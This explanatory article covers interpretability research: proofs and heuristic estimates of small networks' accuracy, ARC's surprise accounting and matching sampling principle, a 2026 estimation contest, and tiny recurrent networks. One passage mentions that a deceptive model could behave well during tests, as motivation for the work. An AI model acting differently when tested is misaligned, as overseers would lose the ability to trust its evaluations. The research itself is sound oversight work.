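Suppose the network assigns the numbers 2, 5, 1, 7 and 4 to places 1 to 5. The neuron for object 1 and place 3 takes the number of the place from which the second rearrangement fills place 3, and subtracts the number of the place where the first rearrangement puts object 1. If these are places 4 and 2, the neuron outputs 7 − 5 = 2 and lowers by 2 the logit of every answer that moves object 1 to place 3. If both are place 4, object 1 does end up in place 3, and the neuron outputs 7 − 7 = 0.

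The neurons therefore lower the logit of every wrong answer but never that of the right one. For the five moves that make up any answer, the five differences add up to zero, because the same five numbers appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the answer is wrong, some of the differences are not zero, so at least one is positive and its neuron lowers that answer's logit.

This also explained why networks in the earlier results learned one four-dimensional representation much more often than another of the same size. The smallest suitable set for the common one has 5 vectors, so it needs 25 neurons, while the other has 10 and needs 100. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) later examined theoretically whether training leads networks to representations of this kind for groups in general.

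### Comparing the explanations by proof

Stander and colleagues had supported the coset explanation with interventions. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks that add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets in this group are single numbers and the whole group, so the coset explanation cannot apply. The table gives the accuracy after each intervention.

| Change to the network | Rearranging five objects | Addition modulo 53 |
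|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the two inputs' embeddings | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of one embedding | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the sign of both | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values instead of setting negatives to zero | 100% | 99.88% |

The results go in the same direction for both tasks, so they do not support cosets over other mechanisms.

Wu and colleagues turned the explanations into compact proofs, following Gross and colleagues. They trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. For each network, a program uses the explanation to build an idealised network, then counts the inputs on which the right answer's lead over the next-best answer is larger than any error the idealisation could cause. With the new explanation, the idealised network has the same lead on all 14,400 inputs, so the program needs to run the idealised network only once.

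These proofs took an average of 0.75 seconds, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. They showed that 45 of the 100 networks were at least 95% accurate. The average bound was only 50.4%, compared with 100% from checking every input, because the proofs gave good bounds for about half the networks and zero for most of the rest. The coset explanation gave a bound of zero for every network, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from the earlier representation-based explanation either.

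Many of the failures occurred because the equivalent of the five place numbers varied from neuron to neuron or because some of the required neurons were missing. The 55 networks without either problem had an average bound of 91.7%.

A high bound strongly supports an explanation, but a bound of zero is weaker evidence against one. Wu and colleagues had to choose how to turn the coset explanation into a proof, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. Their result shows that the explanation leaves too much unspecified for their proof to work, not that it describes the neurons incorrectly.

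### Which parts of the explanations lasted

The features in the first explanations have mostly held up. Later researchers still find circles in many of the networks that add, and matrices and cosets in those that combine rearrangements. They mainly revised how the network gets from one feature to the next, at the steps where the original evidence was weakest. Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues knew what went into the perceptron and what came out, and later researchers corrected their accounts of what happened in between.

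Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks. The weights of all 100 fit both earlier descriptions, but 45 of the networks did not fit the new explanation, so finding the right features was not enough to explain every network.

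## Estimating performance from an explanation without a proof

A proof that fails gives almost no information about a network's accuracy. For example, some networks combined rearrangements almost perfectly, but the proofs gave a lower bound of zero on their accuracy. ARC is looking for a method between such proofs and ordinary interpretability, using arguments that new information could overturn but that are exact enough for a program to turn into a number. A compact proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out, whereas ARC's method treats the omitted parts as having no particular structure.

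### Independence by default

The central assumption is the presumption of independence. For two quantities X and Y with no known connection, the default estimate is

E[XY] = E[X]E[Y]

If one neuron fires on 10% of inputs and another on 20%, the default guess is that they fire together on 2%. If we find that both respond to the same word, we have to revise that guess.

The earlier estimate of N/(ln N)² for twin primes, which are pairs of primes x and x + 2, shows how such revisions work. There is one correction for each prime number:

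- **2:** Because x + 2 is odd whenever x is an odd prime, the estimate doubles.
- **3:** By default, the chance that 3 divides neither number is 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. But 3 divides neither only if x leaves a remainder of 2, which has a chance of 1/3. The estimate falls by a quarter, to 1.5 times the original.
- **5:** The default chance is 16/25 and the real one is 15/25, so the estimate falls to 1.41 times the original.

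Continuing through the larger primes brings the factor to about 1.32. Each correction replaces one default assumption with a calculation, and everything else is still treated as independent.

Christiano and colleagues give two reasons why such an estimate can be wrong. The first is chance. For example, the simple formula predicts about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. The second is that someone may notice a connection that changes the estimate completely, as with x and x + 1. The argument's probabilities account only for chance, so a defeasible argument can assign a probability of 1 to something false.

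The method can give an estimate where neither proof nor experiment is feasible. SHA-256 is a cryptographic function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Nobody could try all 2^256 possible 256-bit inputs to see whether any produces all zeros, but one can estimate the probability by treating the outputs as independent and random. Each input then has a 1 in 2^256 chance of producing all zeros, so the probability that at least one does is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%. Christiano and colleagues also estimated, from a sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory, that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for more than three quarters of them. They warn against taking the figure too seriously, because without a formal method it is hard to tell how often one could argue just as convincingly for something false.

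### What a heuristic estimator should satisfy

To formalise this kind of reasoning, Christiano and colleagues propose a heuristic estimator, a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and any number of arguments about it, and outputs a best guess.

For example, suppose the quantity is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √2, √3 and √5. With no arguments, each digit could equally be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 3 × 4.5 = 13.5. One argument is a calculation that √2 is 1.414213…, so its digit is 3 and the estimate becomes 12. A second argument shows only that √3 is between 1.732050 and 1.732054, so its digit must be 0, 1, 2 or 3 and the estimate falls to 9. The right answer is 3 + 0 + 7 = 10.

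They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

1. The estimate of a constant is that constant.
2. The estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y.
3. Any proof that X is at least zero can be turned into an argument that keeps the estimate from being negative, whatever other arguments the estimator receives.
4. Irrelevant arguments do not change the estimate.
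5. Repeating or reordering arguments does not change it either.
6. If no argument gives a reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their separate estimates.

Simple estimators fail to satisfy even these modest-sounding rules. For example, one estimator always picks the midpoint of the range someone has proved. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined in such a complicated way that nobody can prove anything more about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) equals 1, so they add up to 1. The midpoint estimator gives ½ for each, so its estimates add up to 2, which breaks the second rule. The sensible estimate for each is ¼.

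Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties and could state the fourth and sixth only informally. *Research update*, ARC's summary of its later paper on the subject, adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If it could predict that a certain kind of estimate was usually 2 too low, it should already have added 2 to those estimates.

### An estimate for the largest-number networks

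Wu's estimator for the largest-number transformers applies these ideas to a trained network. According to ARC, it roughly follows the cubic proof but approximates the errors that the proof bounds.

Suppose, for example, that the explained parts of a network put the right answer 5 logits ahead, and 64 small unexplained effects each add or subtract 0.2. In the worst case, the effects subtract 12.8, so a proof has to count the answer as wrong. If the effects are independent, their total is typically about 0.2 × √64 = 1.6 in size. The answer is wrong only if the total is below −5, which has a probability of less than 0.1%, so the estimator counts the answer as almost certainly right.

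The networks are right 99.92% of the time. The cubic proof established an average accuracy of at least 95.3%, and the basic sub-cubic proof established at least 70.2%. According to ARC, Wu's estimates are much closer to the true accuracy than such bounds.

The two estimates are of slightly different quantities, however. Wu estimates "soft accuracy", the average probability that the network gives to the right answer, so an input on which that probability is 60% counts as 0.6 rather than 1. He also considers only lists of four different numbers, which make up 15.2 million of the 16.8 million sequences and exclude hard cases such as one 50 and three 49s.

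Wu's method is also not a general heuristic estimator. He found it confusing to separate the estimator from the argument in this setting, and treats them as one object. People still had to understand the network before designing a calculation for it.

### Surprise accounting

ARC also wants to measure how much an explanation explains. Its first proposal, surprise accounting, measures everything in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing a particular way:

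total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts the choices in the explanation that happened to work out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour remains given the explanation. The two terms resemble the length of a proof and the looseness of its bound, but they can be added because both are measured in bits.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Each half of the circuit combines the same eight inputs through seven gates into one signal, and a final gate combines the two signals. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs.

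| What the explanation points out | Bits to state it | Chance of TRUE on each input | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 78.1% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| The AND and OR gates are also swapped between the halves | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

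The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the chance of TRUE. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR takes one bit and reduces the remaining surprise by almost 150 bits.

The next step compares the 15 places in one half where a NOT gate could be with the matching places in the other half. At the eight inputs, exactly one place in each pair has a NOT gate. In the other seven pairs, either both places have one or neither does. So the signals start out as opposites, with a correlation of −1. If nothing is known about the AND and OR gates, each layer halves the correlation, and after three layers it is −0.125. Negatively correlated signals are less likely to both be false, so the chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 0.781. This improves the total by less than a tenth of a bit.

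But wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Pointing this out takes another seven bits and shows that the two halves always output opposite values. One of them must be TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE. The best explanation of this circuit is a proof, but that need not be so for other circuits. For a circuit that scrambles its input as SHA-256 does, ARC expects no explanation to do better than treating the output as random.

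Under surprise accounting, a lookup table can explain a network that has memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the network has learned a rule instead, an explanation that uses the rule should need fewer bits than the table.

ARC hopes to find explanations automatically, by using gradient descent to adjust the parameters of a general explanation so that the total surprise falls while the network trains. The third row of the table suggests one difficulty, since a researcher who stopped there would have found half the pattern but seen almost no improvement in the score to show that they were on the right track.

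### Competing with random sampling

Since 2025, ARC has mostly used another measure, the accuracy of an estimate for a given amount of computation. The estimate is compared with random sampling, which runs the network on random inputs and averages the results.

Sampling is hard to beat as a way to estimate performance. With k samples, its expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by k. For a network that is right 99% of the time, 10,000 samples give a typical error of 0.1 percentage points, however complicated the network is. Reducing the error to 0.01 points takes a million samples.

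Sampling is much worse at estimating the probability of rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical detector that reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Someone who knows this structure can estimate each probability separately with a few million samples in all, instead of the 10¹⁸ or so needed by only watching the detector.

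ARC conjectures that an estimate from structure can always at least match sampling. It calls this the matching sampling principle. Roughly, it states that for every type of network there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation, no more than a constant factor longer than the list of weights, such that for any tolerance ε:

- G takes no longer than a constant multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs.
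- On average, (G's estimate − true average)² ≤ ε² × variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves with 1/ε² inputs.
- G is mechanistic.

One way to cheat is to put the answer in the explanation. To prevent this, ARC divides the network's input into a context c and the rest. The estimator has to estimate the average output for a randomly chosen c, and the explanation is too short to list an answer for every c.

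ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Informally, a mechanistic estimator deduces the answer from the network's structure, without assuming that unseen inputs resemble the ones it has checked. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network with 20 binary inputs has an average output of 0, and the estimator then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling method would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator should answer 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it has no explanation of why the other inputs would also give 1. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, applies the same restriction to every part of the network, since two neurons that rise and fall together on 100 samples might not do so in general.

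ARC expects an estimator that relies on an explanation to do as well as sampling, because it argues that a discrepancy too large to be due to chance must have a cause in the structure. For example, a simple argument might suggest that a circuit outputs 1 half the time when it really does so 49% of the time. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 inputs. If the discrepancy arises because several gates use the same inputs, the explanation can include that fact. If instead only the first ten input bits matter, and by chance 49% of their 1,024 combinations give 1, the explanation can specify those bits and the estimator can check the combinations. If it has time for only 512, it can assume that half of the rest give 1, which is still slightly better than sampling.

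ARC expects these explanations, unlike the ones researchers write for one another, to be in a formal language and possibly as long and unreadable as the network. A program would use them to answer questions, and no person would need to understand them. *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) gives the example of a chess network that sometimes does not try to win. The estimator should give a lower probability of winning in those games, though it would never report that the network "is not trying".

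### Random networks

ARC's clearest success so far is with networks whose weights are still random, as they are before training. Its May 2026 paper, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, estimates the average output of multi-layer perceptrons over normally distributed inputs without running the networks on any inputs. The method, cumulant propagation, calculates summary statistics of the activations, called cumulants, one layer at a time. The simplest cumulants are averages, variances and covariances, and higher ones describe how three or more neurons vary together.

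A tiny network illustrates their purpose. It has one input x, with mean 0 and variance 1, and two neurons that output x and −x, with negative values set to zero. A third neuron adds their outputs, subtracts 1, and sets negative results to zero. Its true average output is 0.17.

The first two neurons each have an average output of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. If they were independent, their sum would have a variance of 0.68, and treating the sum as normally distributed would give an estimate of 0.24 for the third neuron. But the first two neurons never fire together, so their covariance is −0.16 and the variance of their sum is only 0.36, which lowers the estimate to 0.15. The remaining error arises because the sum is not normally distributed, and higher cumulants can describe how it differs.

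ARC proves that, for a sufficiently wide network of fixed depth, its best algorithm reaches the same squared error as sampling with about 1/n of the computation, where n is the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, its algorithms beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

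The advantage was even larger for rare events. With about as much arithmetic as running N samples, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. A million samples would usually contain no example of an event with a probability of one in 100 million.

The method has limits besides the random weights. It often takes longer than sampling on real hardware, because ARC did not try to optimise it for speed. The compute it needs also grows faster with depth than sampling's does. And the algorithm leaves out particular high-order cumulants that training can make important. ARC suspects that an explanation, updated at every training step, could be used to identify which ones to include, but it has not shown how to produce one.

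ARC has found competitive estimates for some other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers three: the fraction of all directions that lies on the right side of many random planes, the number of solutions to random logical formulas, and the permanent of a random matrix (a relative of the determinant). None of these problems involves anything learned, so the estimator needs no explanation beyond the problem itself. They test only the part of the principle about computation, not the part about explanations.

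### The 2026 estimation contest

In June 2026, ARC invited others to improve on its algorithms. The task, described in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026), was to estimate the average outputs of random perceptrons from their weights. AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, counted every arithmetic operation toward a fixed limit, so faster hardware gave no advantage. Contestants could use any method, including sampling.

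The first main phase used networks 256 neurons wide with 32 layers, eight times as many layers as in ARC's experiments. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that the best methods in that phase tended to be variations of sampling. For the second phase, which closed on 17 October, the organisers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, partly so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive.

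*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a participant's survey of the entrants' reports, found that several strong entries used quasi-Monte Carlo, which replaces random inputs with a set chosen to be spread more evenly. One team also built a purely mechanistic estimator. Its error in the last layer was 77% lower than that of a version of ARC's method that tracks cumulants up to the third order, but 7.94 times that of quasi-Monte Carlo on the same networks.

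Structure helped when combined with sampling. The same team calculated mechanistically what the average activations partway through a network should be, compared them with its samples, and used the difference to correct the final estimate. This reduced the error by 17.6%. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026) describes a second-phase entry that averaged two estimates, giving 75% of the weight to a method that tracks covariances and 25% to sampling.

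The first phase is consistent with ARC's own warning about depth. It does not refute the matching sampling principle, because the principle is only that a good enough estimator exists. This also makes the principle hard to test, since any failure to find an estimator could mean that people have not looked hard enough.

### A stronger conjecture fails

For about six months, ARC worked on a more ambitious conjecture that would have been easier to test. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/n for n samples, and the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always has squared errors with a finite sum, which requires them to shrink slightly faster than 1/n.

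This property was attractive because it is purely formal, so AI systems could have searched for estimators that have it without anyone having to define "mechanistic". In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) found such estimators for several problems, including random logical formulas. But in a joint project with OpenAI, one of the company's internal models found a counterexample to the general conjecture, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it.

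The counterexample does not affect the matching sampling principle, which requires only that a method do as well as sampling. Hilton and colleagues describe it as weak evidence against ARC's main conjectures and stronger evidence against the prospect of finding a simple formal substitute for them. The substitute would have been imperfect anyway, because quasi-Monte Carlo often has the same property and is not mechanistic.

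### Do the explanations exist, and can anyone find them?

ARC's programme depends on two assumptions, which Christiano calls bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, because physicists and mathematicians nearly always eventually explain the surprising regularities they find, and he sees neural networks as more complicated than other computations but not different in kind. Currently, though, nobody can predict how often GPT-5.6 will solve a simple type of mathematics problem without running it.

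One objection is that some of a language model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. A model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, and its weights only record that fact. Researchers have to take such facts as given when they explain the model. But if they also take as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to, the explanation leaves out what they want to check, since a deceptive model could behave the same way during tests.

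It is hard to say how deep an explanation should go. A model might have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without connecting the two. A search that rewarded deeper explanations could use up its time deriving the theory of gravity, which the model never learned, before finding what makes the model behave well.

Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, accepts that no realistic application can avoid this problem, because any model that might be dangerous has learned from real data. He expects the problem to become more tractable once researchers have formal explanations. He also thinks that a formal framework that convincingly applied to neural networks would probably be useful even if ARC's larger plan failed. Winer still lists a way to deal with real-world inputs as one of the things the plan needs.

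Christiano's second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains. If so, a search that runs alongside training could find explanations using about as much compute as training itself. He considers this bet much riskier than the first and thinks it is less than 50% likely to be right. Mathematicians working by hand have managed to explain the patterns they found, but this is weak evidence about patterns that gradient descent finds in billions of weights.

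In August 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations of trained models automatically, handling real-world data, and answering questions that sampling cannot. He also thought that if the approach was going to fail, there was a significant chance ARC would find out within 6 to 12 months.

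The estimates would also need protection against cherry-picked arguments, and no formal method for providing it exists. ARC has not yet met its own standard on very small trained networks. The largest network it believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, and it has tried and failed to understand one with 432.

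## How far complete explanation has got: recurrent networks of 10 to 432 parameters

The networks of 32 and 432 parameters belong to AlgZoo, a collection of very small trained networks that ARC released in January 2026. ARC thinks interpretability researchers have worked too much on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the tasks in AlgZoo, so anyone who hopes to explain a language model completely should first be able to explain a network with a few hundred parameters.

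ARC has spent most of its time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For 3, 1, 5, 4 the right answer is "fourth", because only 5 is larger than 4. The networks are recurrent, so they read one number at a time and update their activations after each. The whole computation is

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

logits = W_oh hₙ

Here x₀, x₁ and so on are the numbers, hₜ is the list of activations after the network has read t numbers, and the W's are tables of weights. All neurons start at zero, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W_oh turns the final activations into one logit for each position. With d neurons and n numbers, the network has d² + d + nd parameters.

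The target property is accuracy on lists of numbers drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each list length, ARC also used what it had learned to build a more accurate network by hand.

| Neurons | Numbers in the list | Parameters | Accuracy | Accuracy of the hand-built network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | 100% |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
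| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% |

### Ten parameters and six regions

The second-largest of two numbers is simply the smaller one. After rescaling the two neurons, A and B, so that their input weights are 1 and −1, the updates are

new A = ReLU(x − pA + qB)

new B = ReLU(−x + rA − sB)

where p and s are between 0 and 1, and q and r are at least 1. At the end, A raises the logit of the first position and lowers that of the second, and B does the opposite.

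Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step, A is x₀ and B is zero. After the second, A is ReLU(x₁ − px₀) and B is ReLU(rx₀ − x₁), so there are three possibilities:

- If x₁ is below px₀, only B is active and the network picks the second number. This is right, because p is at most 1 and x₁ must be smaller than x₀.
- If x₁ is above rx₀, only A is active and the network picks the first number, which is also right.
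- If x₁ is in between, both neurons are active and the answer depends on the balance between them.

A negative x₀ gives three more regions in the same way. In each of the six regions, the second position's logit minus the first's is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, with positive coefficients that differ by region. The network can make mistakes only in the two regions where both neurons are active. There it changes its answer at a₀x₀ = a₁x₁ instead of at the correct boundary, x₀ = x₁.

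ARC found that the two coefficients in these regions are equal to within about one part in 2,048. On a graph of x₁ against x₀, the network's dividing line is therefore at an angle of about 1/4,096 of a radian to the diagonal. The network is wrong only in the wedges between the two lines, one on each side of the origin, which together cover 1/2,048 of a radian. The random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, and a full circle is 2π radians, so the predicted error rate is 1 in 2π × 2,048, or about 1 in 13,000. The measured rate is very close. Estimating the rate this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

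By surprise accounting, which adds the bits needed to state an explanation to the surprise that remains, the total is about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four recurrent weights is larger or smaller than 1.
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each region with one active neuron. (These comparisons seem to follow from the sizes of the recurrent weights, so a tidier account might save the 4 bits.)
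- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each.

Almost no surprise remains, because the calculation is nearly exact. ARC counts a network as fully understood if the total is no larger than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. If one in 2^40 random weight settings did as well, training would have supplied about 40 bits. ARC considers that plausible here, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal.

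The hand-built version sets p, q, r and s to exactly 1, so the network's final activations are ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁), and its output is always correct.

### Thirty-two parameters and approximate symmetries

Checking every region is a reasonable way to explain a network with six regions. But the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, and an explanation that checks them all soon takes more bits than the weights. For the network with four neurons and three numbers, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

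In the hand-built two-neuron network, reversing the signs of both inputs swaps the activations of A and B, which swaps the two logits. For example, the inputs 3 and 1 give final activations of 0 and 2, while −3 and −1 give 2 and 0. Because of this symmetry, checking the three regions where x₀ is positive also covers the other three.

For three numbers, the task has a similar symmetry, because the second-largest number is the middle one and stays in the middle when all three change sign. A trained network may have such a symmetry only approximately. For example, two weights that would be equal under exact symmetry might be 0.98 and 1.01. An estimate that treats them as equal takes less computation but has a small error. Calculating the effect of the difference removes that error but uses some of the computation saved.

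ARC estimated the 32-parameter network's accuracy in two ways, using different symmetries and different amounts of computation. An estimate for a single network could be close by luck, so ARC also tested noisy versions of the network. It added enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy significantly, then averaged the squared error over these versions. Its method was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC is less sure that it fully understands this network than it was about the smaller one.

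### The running maximum

The 432-parameter network has 16 neurons, each of which can be on or off at each of ten steps. That makes 160 on-off switches, too many for anyone to check every region. ARC looked for features instead, starting with neurons that receive little input from the rest of the network. The formulas below use the network's rounded weights.

Neurons 2 and 4, written n₂ and n₄, depend almost entirely on each other and the new number x:

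new n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄)

new n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄)

The sum of neurons 2 and 4 is the largest number so far, or zero if no number has been positive. Suppose the sum is M before the network reads a number x. Neuron 2 becomes M, and neuron 4 becomes x − M if x is larger than M and zero otherwise, so the new sum is the larger of x and M. Since the sum starts at zero, the result holds at every step. Neuron 2 stores the previous maximum, and neuron 4 stores how much the latest number raised it.

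### Maxima that leave one number out

Neurons 6 and 7 compare the new number with what neurons 2 and 4 have stored:

new n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x)

new n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x)

Since ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b, neuron 7's value is the largest number so far (including x) minus x. Neuron 6's value is the same, except that its maximum leaves out the number just before x, which neuron 2 has not yet taken in.

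Neuron 1 combines all four:

new n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x)

At this point, neurons 6 and 7 still hold their values from the previous step. Both values are a maximum minus the same number, so that number cancels in n₆ − n₇, which equals the maximum with one number left out, minus the full maximum. Adding n₂ + n₄, which is the full maximum, cancels the second term. Neuron 1 therefore holds a maximum that leaves out the number two places before x, again minus x.

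The table follows the list 3, 1, 5, 4 through the five neurons.

| After reading | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 | Neuron 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the latest number, 4, to the last three entries in the bottom row gives three maxima. The maximum of the whole list is 5 (neuron 7). Without the third number it is 4 (neuron 6), and without the second number it is still 5 (neuron 1). Leaving out a number lowers the maximum only if that number is the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. So the third number is the largest, and the second-largest is 4.

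ARC extended this idea to a hand-built network with 22 neurons. For each of the ten numbers in a list, the network computes the maximum of the other nine, and it is right 99% of the time. Some of its errors may occur because every running maximum starts at zero. In about 1.1% of random lists, fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, so the maximum that should equal the second-largest number stays at zero.

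The ten maxima alone are not enough to solve the task. The lists 5, 4, 1, 0 and 5, 1, 4, 0 have the same maxima whichever position is left out, but their second-largest numbers are in different positions. Any network that does well must also store some information about where the second-largest number was.

### What the five neurons leave unexplained

ARC does not consider this an explanation of the trained network's accuracy. The five neurons were easier to read because they have few strong connections. Most of the other eleven are densely connected, and ARC has not worked out what they do. It also has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built network, which has six more, so the trained network may reach its 95.3% accuracy largely by a different method.

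The rounded weights are another problem. If neuron 2's weight on itself were 0.97 instead of 1, a maximum of 2.0 would fade to about 1.6 over seven steps, and a later 1.8 would wrongly count as a new maximum. ARC did not track such errors, which matter more in neurons that combine several others.

Most importantly, nobody has turned the features into an adequate estimate of accuracy. To match random sampling, an estimate would have to come within about 0.2 percentage points of the true accuracy using roughly 29 million multiplications, the number needed to run the network on 10,000 lists. ARC says this would be a major breakthrough and has set it as an open challenge. A good method should also work on five more networks of the same design that ARC trained from different random starting weights. ARC expects such a method would have to combine features like these with the region-by-region analysis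 of the smaller networks, and that a program would have to do most of the work.

### Readers' attempts

Several readers took up the challenge online. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and fitted a formula to what each receives from the other neurons:

recurrent input to neuron i ≈ aᵢ(δ) × M + bᵢ(δ) × max(S, 0)

M and S are the largest and second-largest numbers so far, and δ is the number of steps since the largest arrived. The formula's fit had an R² of 0.992, but closer to 0.95 on some subsets of the data.

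This agrees well with the features above. Neuron 7 receives the running maximum, so a is always 1 and b is always 0. Neuron 6 receives the maximum excluding the latest number. This equals M unless the latest number is the largest, when it equals S (or zero, if S is negative), so a and b switch to 0 and 1 when δ is 0. For neuron 1, they switch when δ is 1. The reader's formula extends the pattern to neuron 8 and allows coefficients between 0 and 1.

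But an R² of 0.992 leaves errors of about 9% of the input's typical variation, and 0.95 leaves about 22%. The second- and third-largest of ten random numbers are only 0.35 apart on average, so small errors could matter in close cases, which are probably where the network makes most of its mistakes. The reader had also obtained the coefficients from the network's activations and could only partly explain how the weights produce those coefficients. The reader had not examined most of the other neurons, or how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's position.

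Martin Keane made more progress on that question. He found that ablating almost any neuron badly damages accuracy, so the network does use the eleven unexplained neurons. It seems to encode its answer in two ways, depending on whether the second-largest number comes before or after the largest. In his description, the activations move along a spiral with each step, and the output weights convert the angle into a position. A correction about a quarter as large helps separate the position of the second-largest number from that of the largest.

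Keane also found that accuracy rises to 100% if all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. This made the network much easier to study, but an account of how it handles two numbers on their own can't explain why it gets 4.7% of full lists wrong. Those errors must depend on the other eight numbers.

Another participant asked Keane whether he could turn his argument into an estimate of accuracy, which would mean deducing correlations from the weights instead of observing them. He made some progress by working out which neurons are active at each step. Given the active neurons, the steps between inputs are linear, so he could multiply their weights together. This gives 90 tables, one for each pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. The tables are fairly simple. When the largest number comes first, three channels account for 94% to 98% of the variation in the logits, and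 when the second-largest comes first, a single channel accounts for 87% to 93%. Keane did not report an estimate of the network's accuracy.

### AI systems that read weights

No person or AI system seems to have published a complete explanation of the 432-parameter network by early December 2026. Winer wrote in June that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. ARC's researchers already use AI extensively in their technical work, according to *Returning to ARC*.

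AI systems can now solve some related problems. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026), in *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra small networks to analyse, repair or build, and let it run a network at most 50 times per problem. In one task, a recurrent network of about 20 neurons contained six hidden counters, and Astra had to work out how many steps each output would take to repeat. The answer could exceed ten trillion steps, far more than Astra could run. Astra read the counters' periods from the weights, combined them using the Chinese remainder theorem, and solved all 20 versions of the task without running the network.

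That network is about the size of AlgZoo's largest network for finding the second-largest number, but a program wrote its weights. Astra solved all 478 problems with such weights, and 241 of its 243 failures involved weights learned in training. Small size therefore does not make a trained network easy to read. Still, most of those failures also involved real data that Astra could not see, such as photographs. On problems with learned weights but no unseen real data, which are closer to AlgZoo's, it failed only 6% of the time. Progress has also been quick. On 30 problems chosen mostly because Astra had done poorly on them, it solved 13, while its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved 29.

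It is less clear whether such systems follow a network's computation from beginning to end. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) tested whether a language model could tell from the weights of small image classifiers what they had learned to recognise. The model recovered some real structure but showed no sign of tracing the steps between input and output. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani also graded Astra on whether its answers worked, and in the failures they examined, it had relied on assumptions it never properly checked. A lucky assumption is less likely to succeed in ARC's challenge, because the same method has to estimate the accuracy of many altered versions of the network.
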